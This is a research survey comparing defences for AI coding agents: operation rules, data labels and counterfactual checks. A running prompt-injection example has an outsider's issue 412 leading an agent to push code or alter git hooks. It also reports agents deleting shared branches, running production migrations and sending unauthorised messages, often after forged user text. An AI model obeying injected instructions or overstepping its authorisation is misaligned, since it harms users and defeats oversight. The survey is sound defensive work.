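All 18 runs with only trusted inputs finished, compared with 12 of the 33 that included something untrusted. The combination of untrusted and confidential data accounts for the whole difference. In 18 of the 21 failed runs, FLOWSH blocked either a network request or a call to an outside service that needed approval. An agent that handles a stranger's issue in a private repository works with this combination all the time, so developers of private software will probably face more interruptions than the averages suggest.

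In 39 of 45 attack runs with an approver available, FLOWSH's first request concerned the attack itself, so a user would see the dangerous request before growing tired of harmless ones. Kim and colleagues used a simulated approver that never made a mistake, and did not test whether real users would answer correctly.

Tasks took 17–34% longer with FLOWSH than in the lax sandbox and used 17–55% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). A single shell call took 412–982 milliseconds, compared with 61–78 milliseconds in the lax sandbox. Most of the extra time went on identifying the files a command had opened and looking up their labels.

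### When labels spread too far

FLOWSH often gives data a more restrictive label than the data needs. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and treats every output of a command as influenced by every input. If a command writes a harmless log and then opens customers.csv, the log becomes confidential, because FLOWSH does not track the order of these events. To separate the flows inside each program, FLOWSH would need special support for every programming language the agent might use.

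The model's context has the same problem on a larger scale. After enough mixing, everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and suggests measuring how much each input influenced an output, for example by removing the input and seeing whether the model's actions change. The paper describes this as an open problem. Such a measurement would also make the guarantee less certain, because a wrong estimate could remove a label that the data still needed.

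Labels can also be too coarse at the source. FLOWSH assigns one label to each web server, so a maintainer's release and an outsider's issue on GitHub get the same label. If the developer marks GitHub as untrusted, the agent loses its trusted status when it downloads the team's own code. Marking GitHub as trusted lets an agent that fetches issue 412 through the shell go on to change the hooks without approval. A separate GitHub tool could label each response, and Kim and colleagues used one in their tests.

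Their configuration treats package repositories as trusted, since marking them as untrusted would restrict the agent whenever it installed a package. Many of these repositories let anyone publish packages. An agent that installed a malicious package in an otherwise trusted session would keep its trusted label, and the package's installation script could change a protected file without triggering a prompt.

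### Trusting whoever assigns the labels

All these guarantees depend on the first labels being correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the software that carries and checks them as part of the system's trusted base. If someone wrongly marks customers.csv as public, even a correctly working check will let its contents go anywhere.

For the knowledge tasks, Kim and colleagues set the file labels by hand for each task, and a separate program labelled data from outside services. A developer with thousands of files would have to rely mostly on defaults. FLOWSH's example default treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. Forgetting to label a file therefore causes extra prompts instead of a leak, whereas forgetting to add a file to Copilot's or Cursor's exclusion list can expose it.

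Evidence of where data came from can help label it. A signature can show that a known maintainer wrote a change, so a policy might trust the change. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that knowing a change's origin doesn't establish that it is safe. A maintainer can make a mistake or lose control of an account. Likewise, an untrusted label on issue 412 shows that an outsider wrote it, not that it contains an attack. The context carries that label in both run A and run B.

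### Labels inside a programming language

Researchers have also built the checks into the language the agent writes its actions in. The agent writes a short program instead of making separate tool calls, and a program that breaks the rules will not run.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses Scala to deliver the contents of a protected file inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can process the contents only with pure functions, which cannot write a file, contact a server or have any other outside effect. The result stays in the wrapper. The compiler rejects a program that tries to send the contents elsewhere, so that program never runs. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the model sees only a placeholder.

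The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two models, including injected instructions and direct requests from users for the secrets. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software repairs, MiniMax solved slightly fewer problems when writing Scala (41.7%) than when using ordinary tools (43.3%).

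The compiler cannot check external programs such as Git or a test runner. When the agent starts one, TACIT relies instead on a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. Most coding tasks need such programs, so TACIT's strongest guarantee applies to only part of the work.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell and LIO, an existing library for information-flow control. Each computation has a current label that becomes more restrictive as the computation reads data. LIO raises an error if the computation then tries to write to a destination that does not accept this label. A program can also read untrusted data in an isolated part, which returns a sealed result without changing the label of the rest of the program. This isolation serves the same purpose as the second model in FIDES, but the isolated agent can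 still use tools, as far as its own label permits.

Zhou and colleagues tested their system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. Four recent models resisted all 105 standard attacks without the label rules, so the researchers then tested agents that were forced to carry out the attacker's instructions. ELBA stopped all 735 of these attacks for every model with the rules, compared with 425 to 621 without them. The rules also blocked some legitimate work. Under attack, the models completed 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks with the rules and 494 to 558 without them. In the ordinary tests, ELBA still completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

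A bug in the checking software can undermine any of these systems. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, reduce that risk by writing the central checks in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program. An Agenra label contains a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* such as "credentials", and a trust mark *t* that is either true or false. Its join is

(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂).

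The proofs cover the Lean functions that check each call, but not the Python code that passes calls to them or the people and tools that supply the labels. For example, if an application declares that a tool removes private fields from a report and that the tool's output is public, Agenra changes the label even if some private fields remain.

Even a correct label may also not be enough to decide whether an action is allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send a public summary of a report to Alice once. Checking only the label "public" would let the agent send the summary to someone else or send it ten times, so Agenra needs separate rules for the recipient and the number of attempts.

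## The two designs applied to the same cases

Operation rules and data labels often lead to different decisions about the same action. The decisions depend on how the developer configures each design, so this comparison uses fairly ordinary settings for both.

The operation rules let the agent read and edit project files but require the harness to ask before the agent deletes a remote branch, contacts a web server, changes `.git/hooks`, installs a package or restarts a service.

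The label policy requires a trusted context for consequential actions, which here include deletions, changes to the hooks, installations and restarts. It allows data to leave if the context is trusted or the recipient is permitted to read the data. The agent has read only the developer's request unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Operation rules | Data labels |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared branch that holds no secrets | Ask | Allow |
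| Summarise customers.csv locally | Allow | Allow, and mark the summary confidential |
| Send a web request after reading issue 412 | Ask | Allow |
| Send the same request with customer data in it | Ask | Ask |
| Edit `.git/hooks` before reading the issue | Ask | Allow |
| Edit `.git/hooks` after reading the issue | Ask | Ask |
| Install a package | Ask | Allow, then apply the package repository's label |
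| Restart a production service by mistake | Ask | Allow |

### Mistakes without an attacker

The label check allows the deletion of the shared branch even though colleagues can lose work. The branch contains nothing secret, and only the developer's request led to its deletion.

Anthropic describes a similar incident from its internal log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only their local branches. An ask rule for remote deletions would have given the user a chance to notice the misunderstanding.

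In the restart case, the agent might wrongly believe that it is working on a test server. Anthropic's log contains a similar error, in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Labels allow the restart because the context is trusted and no data leaves. Kolluri and colleagues argue that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model that misreads its task.

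The operation rule requires approval for the restart, whatever its cause. It may still be too coarse. If the same command can restart either a test server or a production server, depending on a setting elsewhere, the rule has to require approval for both or neither.

Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems. Operation rules can limit the harm from both. Integrity labels help only after untrusted text has entered the context, and only with operations that someone has classified as consequential. In tests with a web browser, for example, Kolluri and colleagues counted clicking and typing as consequential, but not hovering or scrolling. If the developer's list omitted restarts, an agent following an attacker's instructions could restart the service without approval.

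### The same operation with different data

Both designs let the agent summarise customers.csv, whereas an exclusion list would stop it from opening the file. The operation-based design then treats the summary as an ordinary project file, while the classification-based design labels it confidential, which restricts where the agent can send it later.

"Locally" here means that the agent doesn't send the summary to anyone. The file's contents still go to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the developer's own machine. Kolluri and colleagues assume the planning model is trusted, so their policies do not check this transfer.

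The operation rule treats the web request the same way whatever data it contains, because the tool and the server stay the same. If the developer changed the rule to "allow", the agent could send out customers' names without a prompt. With "ask", the developer has to approve every harmless request too.

Labels separate the two requests, but less precisely than the table suggests. The system labels everything in the context, so it distinguishes requests made before the agent reads customers.csv from those made after. A later request triggers a prompt even if it contains no customer data, unless the agent has kept the file's contents in a hidden variable. If the agent had not read the issue, the exception for trusted contexts would let it send the customer data.

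The edit to a hook can be identical in both cases. The label-based design allows it when only the developer's words could have prompted it, and requires the developer's approval once the issue could have prompted it. Claude Code's built-in protection of such paths, as Anthropic describes it, requires approval either way. The developer therefore has to approve a new hook even after requesting it, but the prompt can also let them stop an agent that is about to overwrite the team's hook by mistake. When both designs require approval, the developer still has to decide whether the edit belongs to the task.

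### Installing a package

Neither design can establish whether a package is safe. An operation rule can check the install command and the package's name. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, makes a default exception for packages already listed in the project's manifest, its list of dependencies, to avoid prompts for routine installations. But the agent may be able to edit the manifest, so a fixed rule with the same exception would need to use the version from before the agent's changes.

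With labels, the developer must still choose, as in FLOWSH, between trusting every package in a repository and restricting the agent after each installation. A sandbox can limit what the installation script accesses on the developer's machine, but it does not remove any flaw the package introduces into the finished software.

### When one permission covers too much

A permission that specifies only an operation can cover uses with very different risks. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to read email. With that permission, the agent can summarise meeting notes or find password reset links.

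Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that chooses an agent's permissions separately for each task. The system grants the set

*G* = (*D* ∩ *T*) − *X*.

*D* contains the permissions the user's department may hold. *T* contains the permissions a 355-million-parameter model predicts from the task description. *X* contains permissions that company policy forbids in combination with others.

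The tasks come from a dataset in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). A language model wrote 600 tasks for a fictional company and labelled each with the permissions it needed from a list of fifteen. Noyan used 500 to train the prediction model and 100 to test it.

The department limits removed 27.9% of the agent's permissions, weighted by risk, compared with granting all fifteen. Adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%. These percentages include permissions that the agent needed, and the combined system withheld at least one of those in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission, and that tasks should need at least 90% of the permissions it grants (a precision of 0.90). No setting met both conditions.

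Permission to read the database accounted for 25% of the model's unnecessary grants, and 34% after weighting by risk. Noyan attributes this to the permission covering both harmless queries and queries for sensitive records, which even a better model could not separate. The proposed remedy is separate permissions for data of low and high sensitivity, which would add a data classification to an operation-based permission.

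The study does not test this remedy, because the dataset's sensitivity labels were too unreliable. The split would probably also do little for the missing permissions, which were spread almost evenly across twelve of the fifteen.

Noyan evaluated a hypothetical change to another permission, sending email outside the company, in which a fixed allowlist made the decision instead of the model. Average precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks lacking a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%. Since precision is averaged over fifteen permissions, a gain of 0.025 means that precision for this one rose by about 0.375. The model must have been poor at this decision, so the result is weak evidence about whether rules would improve the other fourteen.

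The forbidden combinations use pairs of operations to approximate the movement of data. One rule removes web access from any agent that may also read uploaded files, in case it sends their contents out. These rules changed nothing after the model had narrowed the permissions. Noyan then applied them to the department limits alone, to represent an attacker who had bypassed the model. They reduced three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

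Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair. A system could instead block one permission only after the agent has used the other, much as a label takes effect only after the agent reads the data. Noyan proposes this but did not test it. All 600 tasks were harmless, so the study does not measure how well the system resists attacks.

### Writing a combined policy

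*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding labels to least-privilege access control, not replacing access control with them. A combined policy therefore needs to refer to both operations and data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework designed to support such policies. Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every agent and the agents cannot change it. Each tool in SEAgent has five attributes.

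| Attribute | Possible values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | What the tool acts on |
| Action | Read, write, execute | The kind of operation |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | How much harm the operation could do |
| Privacy | General, personal | The data that the tool returns |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether the returned data might contain hostile text |

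As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. A policy consists of a verdict, a path through this graph, and conditions on the attributes or arguments of the tools along the path. The main policy against prompt injection denies a call to tool *B* if the graph contains a path

*A* → … → *B*

where

- object(*A*) = external and integrity(*A*) = unfiltered;
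- action(*B*) ∈ {write, execute} and sensitivity(*B*) ∈ {moderate, high}.

In the hooks case, *A* is the tool that fetches the issue and *B* is the tool that edits the file. The condition on *A* means that the policy allows the edit until the agent reads the issue, and the condition on *B* means that the agent can still read files afterwards. But if the edit tool counts as moderately sensitive, the policy also stops the agent from repairing the date test, because the agent would be writing to a file after reading an outsider's text. A developer would need to add an exception for source code or use "ask" instead of "deny".

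SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, so the four policies that Ji and colleagues tested would allow the branch deletion and the mistaken restart. The policies don't cover these cases because the researchers assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to. The policy language can cover mistakes too. For example, a developer could add a policy that requires confirmation before every highly sensitive "execute" action, whatever the agent has read.

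The attributes are less suitable for customers.csv because they are assigned to tools, not files. A general file-reading tool has one privacy value whether it opens customers.csv or the project's public instructions, and a shell tool has one set of attributes for everything its commands can do. A policy can match the file's name in the file-reading tool's arguments, but then it has the same weaknesses as other path rules.

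SEAgent checks its most specific policies first and applies the first match, whereas Claude Code applies deny rules first. When a user chooses "always allow this pattern", SEAgent adds a very specific policy that allows the same path in future. This policy can override a broader denial.

In the AgentDojo tests, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark.

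Ji and colleagues measured how often SEAgent wrongly blocked tasks in API-Bank, a separate set of harmless tasks. It blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools, and 5.13% (two tasks) of those that used three or more. In those two tasks, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would remove the protection along with the false alarms.

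None of these tests involved repairing software. Coding agents often read outside text and then write files, so the same policies would probably block more of their legitimate work.

The policies are short, but they depend on many labels. InjecAgent's 80 tools need 400 attribute values. Ji and colleagues compared labels from OpenAI's o1 model with labels that people assigned independently. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 1.00 for the object attribute but only 0.77 for sensitivity.

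In one case, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, while people rated it as moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. The policy against prompt injection does not cover low-sensitivity tools, so the model's label would have exempted this one. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review the model's labels. The attributes also stay fixed while the system runs, so somebody has to revise them when a tool changes.

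### What each design costs

Operation rules need little preparation because nobody has to classify the project's files, but most of the work comes later. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability has to be configured. Auto mode has more than twenty default block rules, and Anthropic tells organisations to list the repositories, storage buckets and domains they trust so that auto mode stops blocking routine internal work. Roy's deny list also had to be revised repeatedly.

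Labels require more work at the start, when someone has to classify the data sources, though defaults reduce this work. Kim and colleagues designed FLOWSH to label copies of customers.csv without a new rule. After setup, people mainly correct labels and approve exceptions when restrictions spread too far.

Splitting work between agents can slow that spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. Some calls brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received this data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the share of all calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

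With four sensitive calls per task, sending all communication through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points, compared with direct links between the agents that needed to exchange data. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered the share. A developer could, for example, give customers.csv to a separate agent. Using more agents also helped, but in densely connected groups the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

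Some harmless calls ran under the sensitive label even in the best arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation had no way to remove labels, so this conclusion partly follows from its design. The simulation also used no language model and counted labelled calls instead of failed tasks, so it is better evidence about which arrangements spread labels least than about how much work a real team would lose.

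Kolluri and colleagues compare interruptions more directly. On AgentDojo, they first made an agent ask for approval before every consequential call, which is an operation rule. They then added labels, so it asked only about calls that broke the label policy. The results below are for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

| Arrangement | Total approvals over completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
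|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ask only when the labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |

Adding labels reduced approvals by about a third without reducing the number of tasks the agent could complete. Prudentia, which plans around the label policy, completed 59.1% of tasks with no approval. As with FLOWSH, the reduction in approvals would probably be smaller for users of current coding products.

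Fewer prompts also mean less protection against mistakes. If the labels exempt the branch deletion and the restart from prompts, the developer loses the chance to stop them. A combined policy can keep an ask rule for these few destructive actions and use labels for the rest.

Kolluri and colleagues report that label-based defences have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this figure overstates the disadvantage of labels, because it compares agents with labels, which complete tasks without human help, to undefended agents that face no limit on approvals. If the undefended agents had to ask before every consequential call and nobody was available to answer, they would complete fewer tasks than the agents with labels.

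A wrong denial is also less disruptive when the agent can continue. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. It returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. When a label caused the denial, trying a different command is less likely to help, because the context keeps its label.

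## Whether a check can recognise a manipulated operation

An operation rule cannot distinguish the push that the developer requested in run A from the push that issue 412 prompted in run B. Labels do not distinguish the two runs either, because the agent reads the outsider's issue in both. A check would need more information to distinguish them, and which information it needs depends on what "authorised" means.

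### Three meanings of "authorised"

People call an agent's action authorised in three different senses:

- The action is *permitted* if it falls within the permissions the agent holds.
- It is *wanted* if the user asked for it or if it serves what the user asked for.
- It is *independent* if no outsider's instruction caused it.

An action can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

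| Action | Permitted | Wanted | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push in run A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The push in run B | Yes | No | No |
| Deleting shared branches after misreading "clean up old branches" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A push that the developer requests but company policy forbids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running extra tests because the issue suggests it, which the developer would welcome | Yes | Yes | No |

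*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the question in a similar way. It defines an action as secure if the agent is still pursuing the user's task, the action serves that task, the instructions behind it come from an acceptable source, and its data goes only where permissions allow. The paper describes a cooking assistant that switches on a microphone to listen for ideas while it suggests recipes. No outsider told it to, but a request for recipes does not authorise recording a conversation.

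To apply the framework, a check would have to identify the user's goal and the inputs that acted as instructions. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would supply this information, but do not claim that anyone can build them perfectly.

### The indistinguishability argument

There is a short argument that some manipulated actions must get past any useful check:

1. A check's verdict depends only on its inputs, and on chance if the check is random.
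2. Some honest run and some manipulated run give the check identical inputs.
3. The check therefore treats both runs alike, and is wrong about one of them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a formal version. In a state of the world *w*, the agent observes

*O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*)),

where *z* is the evidence it has verified and *u* is everything it could not verify. Suppose that *O*(*w*₁) = *O*(*w*₂), but an action is appropriate in *w*₁ and inappropriate in *w*₂. Any policy must then allow the action with the same probability *p* in both states. It blocks the appropriate action with probability 1 − *p* and allows the inappropriate one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Making the policy stricter exchanges one kind of error for the other. The best value of *p* depends on how common attacks are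 and how much harm each error does.

For the date test, this proves that a rule which receives only the agent, the command and the target must make a mistake in run A or run B. It does not prove that every possible check faces a pair of runs it cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, despite their paper's title. Whether such a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify in a particular deployment. They argue, but do not prove, that these pairs will become more common as agents work more independently.

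The argument also doesn't show how often the errors would occur. And a check can ask the user, who knows what they requested, instead of choosing between "allow" and "block".

The argument is therefore weakest at its second step. A designer can challenge that step by giving the check more inputs, until the honest and manipulated runs no longer look the same to it.

### Adding the user's request

The developer mentioned a push in the request for run A but not in the one for run B, so a check that compares the command with the request can allow the first push and block the second.

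Other legitimate and manipulated operations still look the same to a check, because users' requests leave some details for the agent to settle from outside text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the user has told the agent to process approved refunds, a true claim of approval and a false one can have exactly the same wording. The agent could tell them apart by consulting a record of approvals, but each such source verifies only some of the claims that an attacker might invent.

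Users can close some gaps by being more explicit about what needs their approval. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's message combined a task the user had delegated with a request to write to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. No attacker was involved; the agents treated permission for the delegated task as permission for both requests. When the user also stated that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

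An agent may also have the information it needs and fail to use it. In another experiment, an attacking model rewrote emails to make an assistant send a reply when the user had not authorised it to send anything. The rewritten emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and include it in the email. The indistinguishability argument does not explain these failures, because the surrounding software could have recorded that the "user's" words arrived in someone else's email.

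### Adding the origin of the context

A check that tracks where text came from would stop the forged messages from working, because it can avoid treating an email as the user's own instruction, however convincing the quotation inside it.

It helps less with the push, because the untrusted label marks only possible influence and is the same in both runs. Blocking every push from an untrusted context stops the developer's own push in run A, but ignoring the label permits the push in run B.

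Knowing that the issue influenced a particular call would not be enough either, because the issue is supposed to influence the agent, which reads it to find out what is wrong with the test. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without supplying her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool. The tool's answer has to affect the transfer, but the user still chose the recipient.

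### Running the model a second time

A harness can look for the cause of a call by running the model again with part of its input changed, a technique called counterfactual re-execution. If the harness deleted the issue to see whether the agent still proposed the push, most of the agent's legitimate actions would change too, because it would no longer know what to repair. Researchers have tried subtler changes.

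| System | What changes in the comparison | When a call is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | A neutral task replaces the user's request | The model still proposes a similar call |
| AttriGuard | A rewrite weakens the instructions in outside text | The model no longer proposes an equivalent call |
| CausalArmor | One piece of context is missing at a time | An untrusted piece supports the call more than the user's request does |

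*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend on what its user wants. It runs the agent a second time, keeping the results of earlier tool calls but replacing the user's request with a task such as summarising the material and following any instructions in it. If both runs propose similar calls, MELON stops the agent. In run B, the issue alone would probably lead the agent to push, so MELON would catch it.

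On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, MELON reduced successful attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks with MELON, compared with 80.41% without it. MELON wrongly stopped nine of these tasks (9.28%), and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues reasonably regard these tasks as real security risks, even though the users requested them.

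MELON can also block an action the developer requested if text the agent reads calls for the same action. If the issue in run A contained the same instruction to push, the second run would propose a push even without the developer's request, so MELON would block the push.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, avoid this by keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. A language model rewrites structured data as ordinary prose, turns commands into reports of what the text contains, and tones down reasons for acting. A statement that the task requires a certain payment, for instance, becomes a report that the text calls the payment relevant. The second run repeats the agent's earlier actions exactly, so that small differences in planning do not build up. AttriGuard then compares the next call:

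1. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
2. If the tool and arguments match, it allows the call.
3. If only the tool matches, another model judges whether the call fits the user's task.

The push in run A should remain after the rewriting because the developer's request still calls for it, while the push in run B should not.

In the AttriGuard tests, no fixed attack succeeded. Attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent using Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5–82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. AttriGuard reports a loss of about 3% in completed tasks. Another group later tested it with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found losses of 7 to 18 percentage points when nobody was attacking, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the model and the tasks.

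*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) saves effort by cleaning outside text only when it appears to influence the agent more than the user's request does. *AgentSentry* (2026) tracks its comparisons over several steps and lets the agent continue from a repaired context.

### What a second run measures

These systems estimate whether a call is independent of outside control. Ahad and colleagues tested whether this estimate also shows if the user authorised the call. They built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same, but a required value, such as an account number, came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so they reconstructed its influence score and calculated it with two models.

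| Average change in the score (lower looks more like an attack) | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The same value comes from a tool instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

The harmless change lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models, and on average it changed the score more than removing the authorisation did. The score contains some information about attacks, but no threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. With the threshold low enough to flag no authorised action, the Llama score flagged 12 of 48 unauthorised actions and the Gemma score flagged 18.

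AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its final review blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls it received than of the authorised ones, but more of the unauthorised calls matched the second run exactly and so never reached that review.

These were constructed cases in which the researchers, rather than an agent, supplied the unauthorised actions. AttriGuard did better in complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting outside text. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with AttriGuard and 17 of 70 without it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent still completed the authorised action in 12 of 13 cases. In the nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised call, the agent never achieved the authorised result.

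### Data may fill in a task but not extend it

An agent has to use outside text to do its work, so a check needs a rule about what that text may influence. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) proposes that data found while the agent works may fill in the details of an existing task, but may not add operations, recipients or other effects to it. For example, if a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the report's file name. If the result also contains a request to send a copy to someone else, that request does not give the agent authority to send one.

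The researchers write the central point as

Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted(*c*),

meaning that text *O* may have led the agent to propose call *c* without giving it permission to make the call. For the date test, the issue may determine which file the agent edits and what it corrects. It may not add a push. The check can therefore allow the push in run A and block it in run B, even though the agent has read the same issue.

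Their system, SARA, uses language models to apply the rule. It first lists the operations and effects that the user's request allows. Another model examines each tool result without seeing the request and records any actions that the result suggests. Once a result has suggested an action, every later call with outside effects must serve the user's goal, follow from earlier authorised steps, and have an acceptable source for each argument. A suggested email address does not become acceptable just because it appears again in a later search.

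The researchers tested SARA on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes GitHub tasks and depends more on information found along the way.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without and with SARA | Tasks completed when not under attack, without and with SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% → 0.06% | 72.46% → 66.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% → 0.17% | 65.01% → 56.03% |
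| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% → 0.62% | 87.68% → 81.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% → 0.63% | 78.96% → 67.14% |

CaMeL, which stops outside text from changing the plan, allowed slightly fewer attacks than SARA in three of the four settings. But it reduced the share of tasks completed by 16 to 40 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for SARA. This is evidence that letting data fill in details allows agents to complete more tasks.

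Removing parts of SARA gave more direct evidence for both halves of the rule. Without the test of individual arguments, the attack success rate rose to 2.49% on AgentDojo and 2.73% on AgentDyn, because an attack could keep the expected operation and change only its recipient or target. Removing the record of authorised steps did not increase successful attacks, but task completion under attack fell by about 10 and 13 percentage points respectively, because the agent could no longer show where legitimate file names and identifiers had come from.

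SARA has no formal guarantee, since its models can misread a request or a tool result. The attacks used to test it had four fixed styles of wording and did not adapt to the defence. If SARA's model finds no suggested action in the outside text, later calls skip the full review. An attacker might exploit this with text that reads like an ordinary fact. The review would also miss a mistake that the agent made on its own.

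### "Do what the issue says"

The rule assumes that the user's request limits what the agent may do. If the developer tells the agent to do what issue 412 says, and the issue includes an instruction to push, the push arguably falls within the request. The developer may have meant only the repair, but a check cannot detect an intention the developer didn't state.

Researchers mostly exclude requests that leave decisions to outside content. SARA does not cover users who hand over all decisions this way. The AttriGuard tests left out 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases, partly for this reason. Their low attack rates are therefore weak evidence of how safe it is to give a coding agent an issue and ask it to do the work, which is a common way of using one.

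*SIEVE* (2025) describes a failure of this kind, in which a user asks an agent to follow the action item in a calendar event whose description an attacker has replaced. The request matches the event, and nothing the agent has seen reveals what the original description contained. Even a check that had the user's request, the source of the text and a second run could not distinguish the altered description from the genuine one. The user might not know which was genuine either. An authenticated copy of the original would distinguish them, but it would be evidence from outside the run.

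Many requests delegate less than this. AttriGuard describes a user who asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language determines which of them receives the email, but nothing on the page can authorise an email to Carol. Similarly, a developer who asks the agent to make the code changes described in an issue has let an outsider influence the code, but has not authorised a push.

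### When an outsider chooses a value

An attacker may also leave the operation alone and choose something inside it. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, offers a precise standard for deciding when this counts as an attack. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and reads outside text as data, but never obeys instructions in it. If outside text can change what the agent does, every resulting run *τ* must have a matching reference run *τ*′ with

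*TE*(*τ*′) = *TE*(*τ*),

where *TE* is the ordered list of the run's trusted inputs and its effects, such as payments. The reference run may contain different outside text.

Suppose that a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and an attacker can write the invoice. Dongol considers three instructions that it might contain:

- If the invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, the payment passes. The attacker could have written Mallory's name in the payee field, and the reference agent would have paid her too.
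- If it tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, the extra payment fails, because the reference agent pays only once.
- If it tells the agent to delete Bob's email, the deletion fails, because the reference agent never deletes anything for this task.

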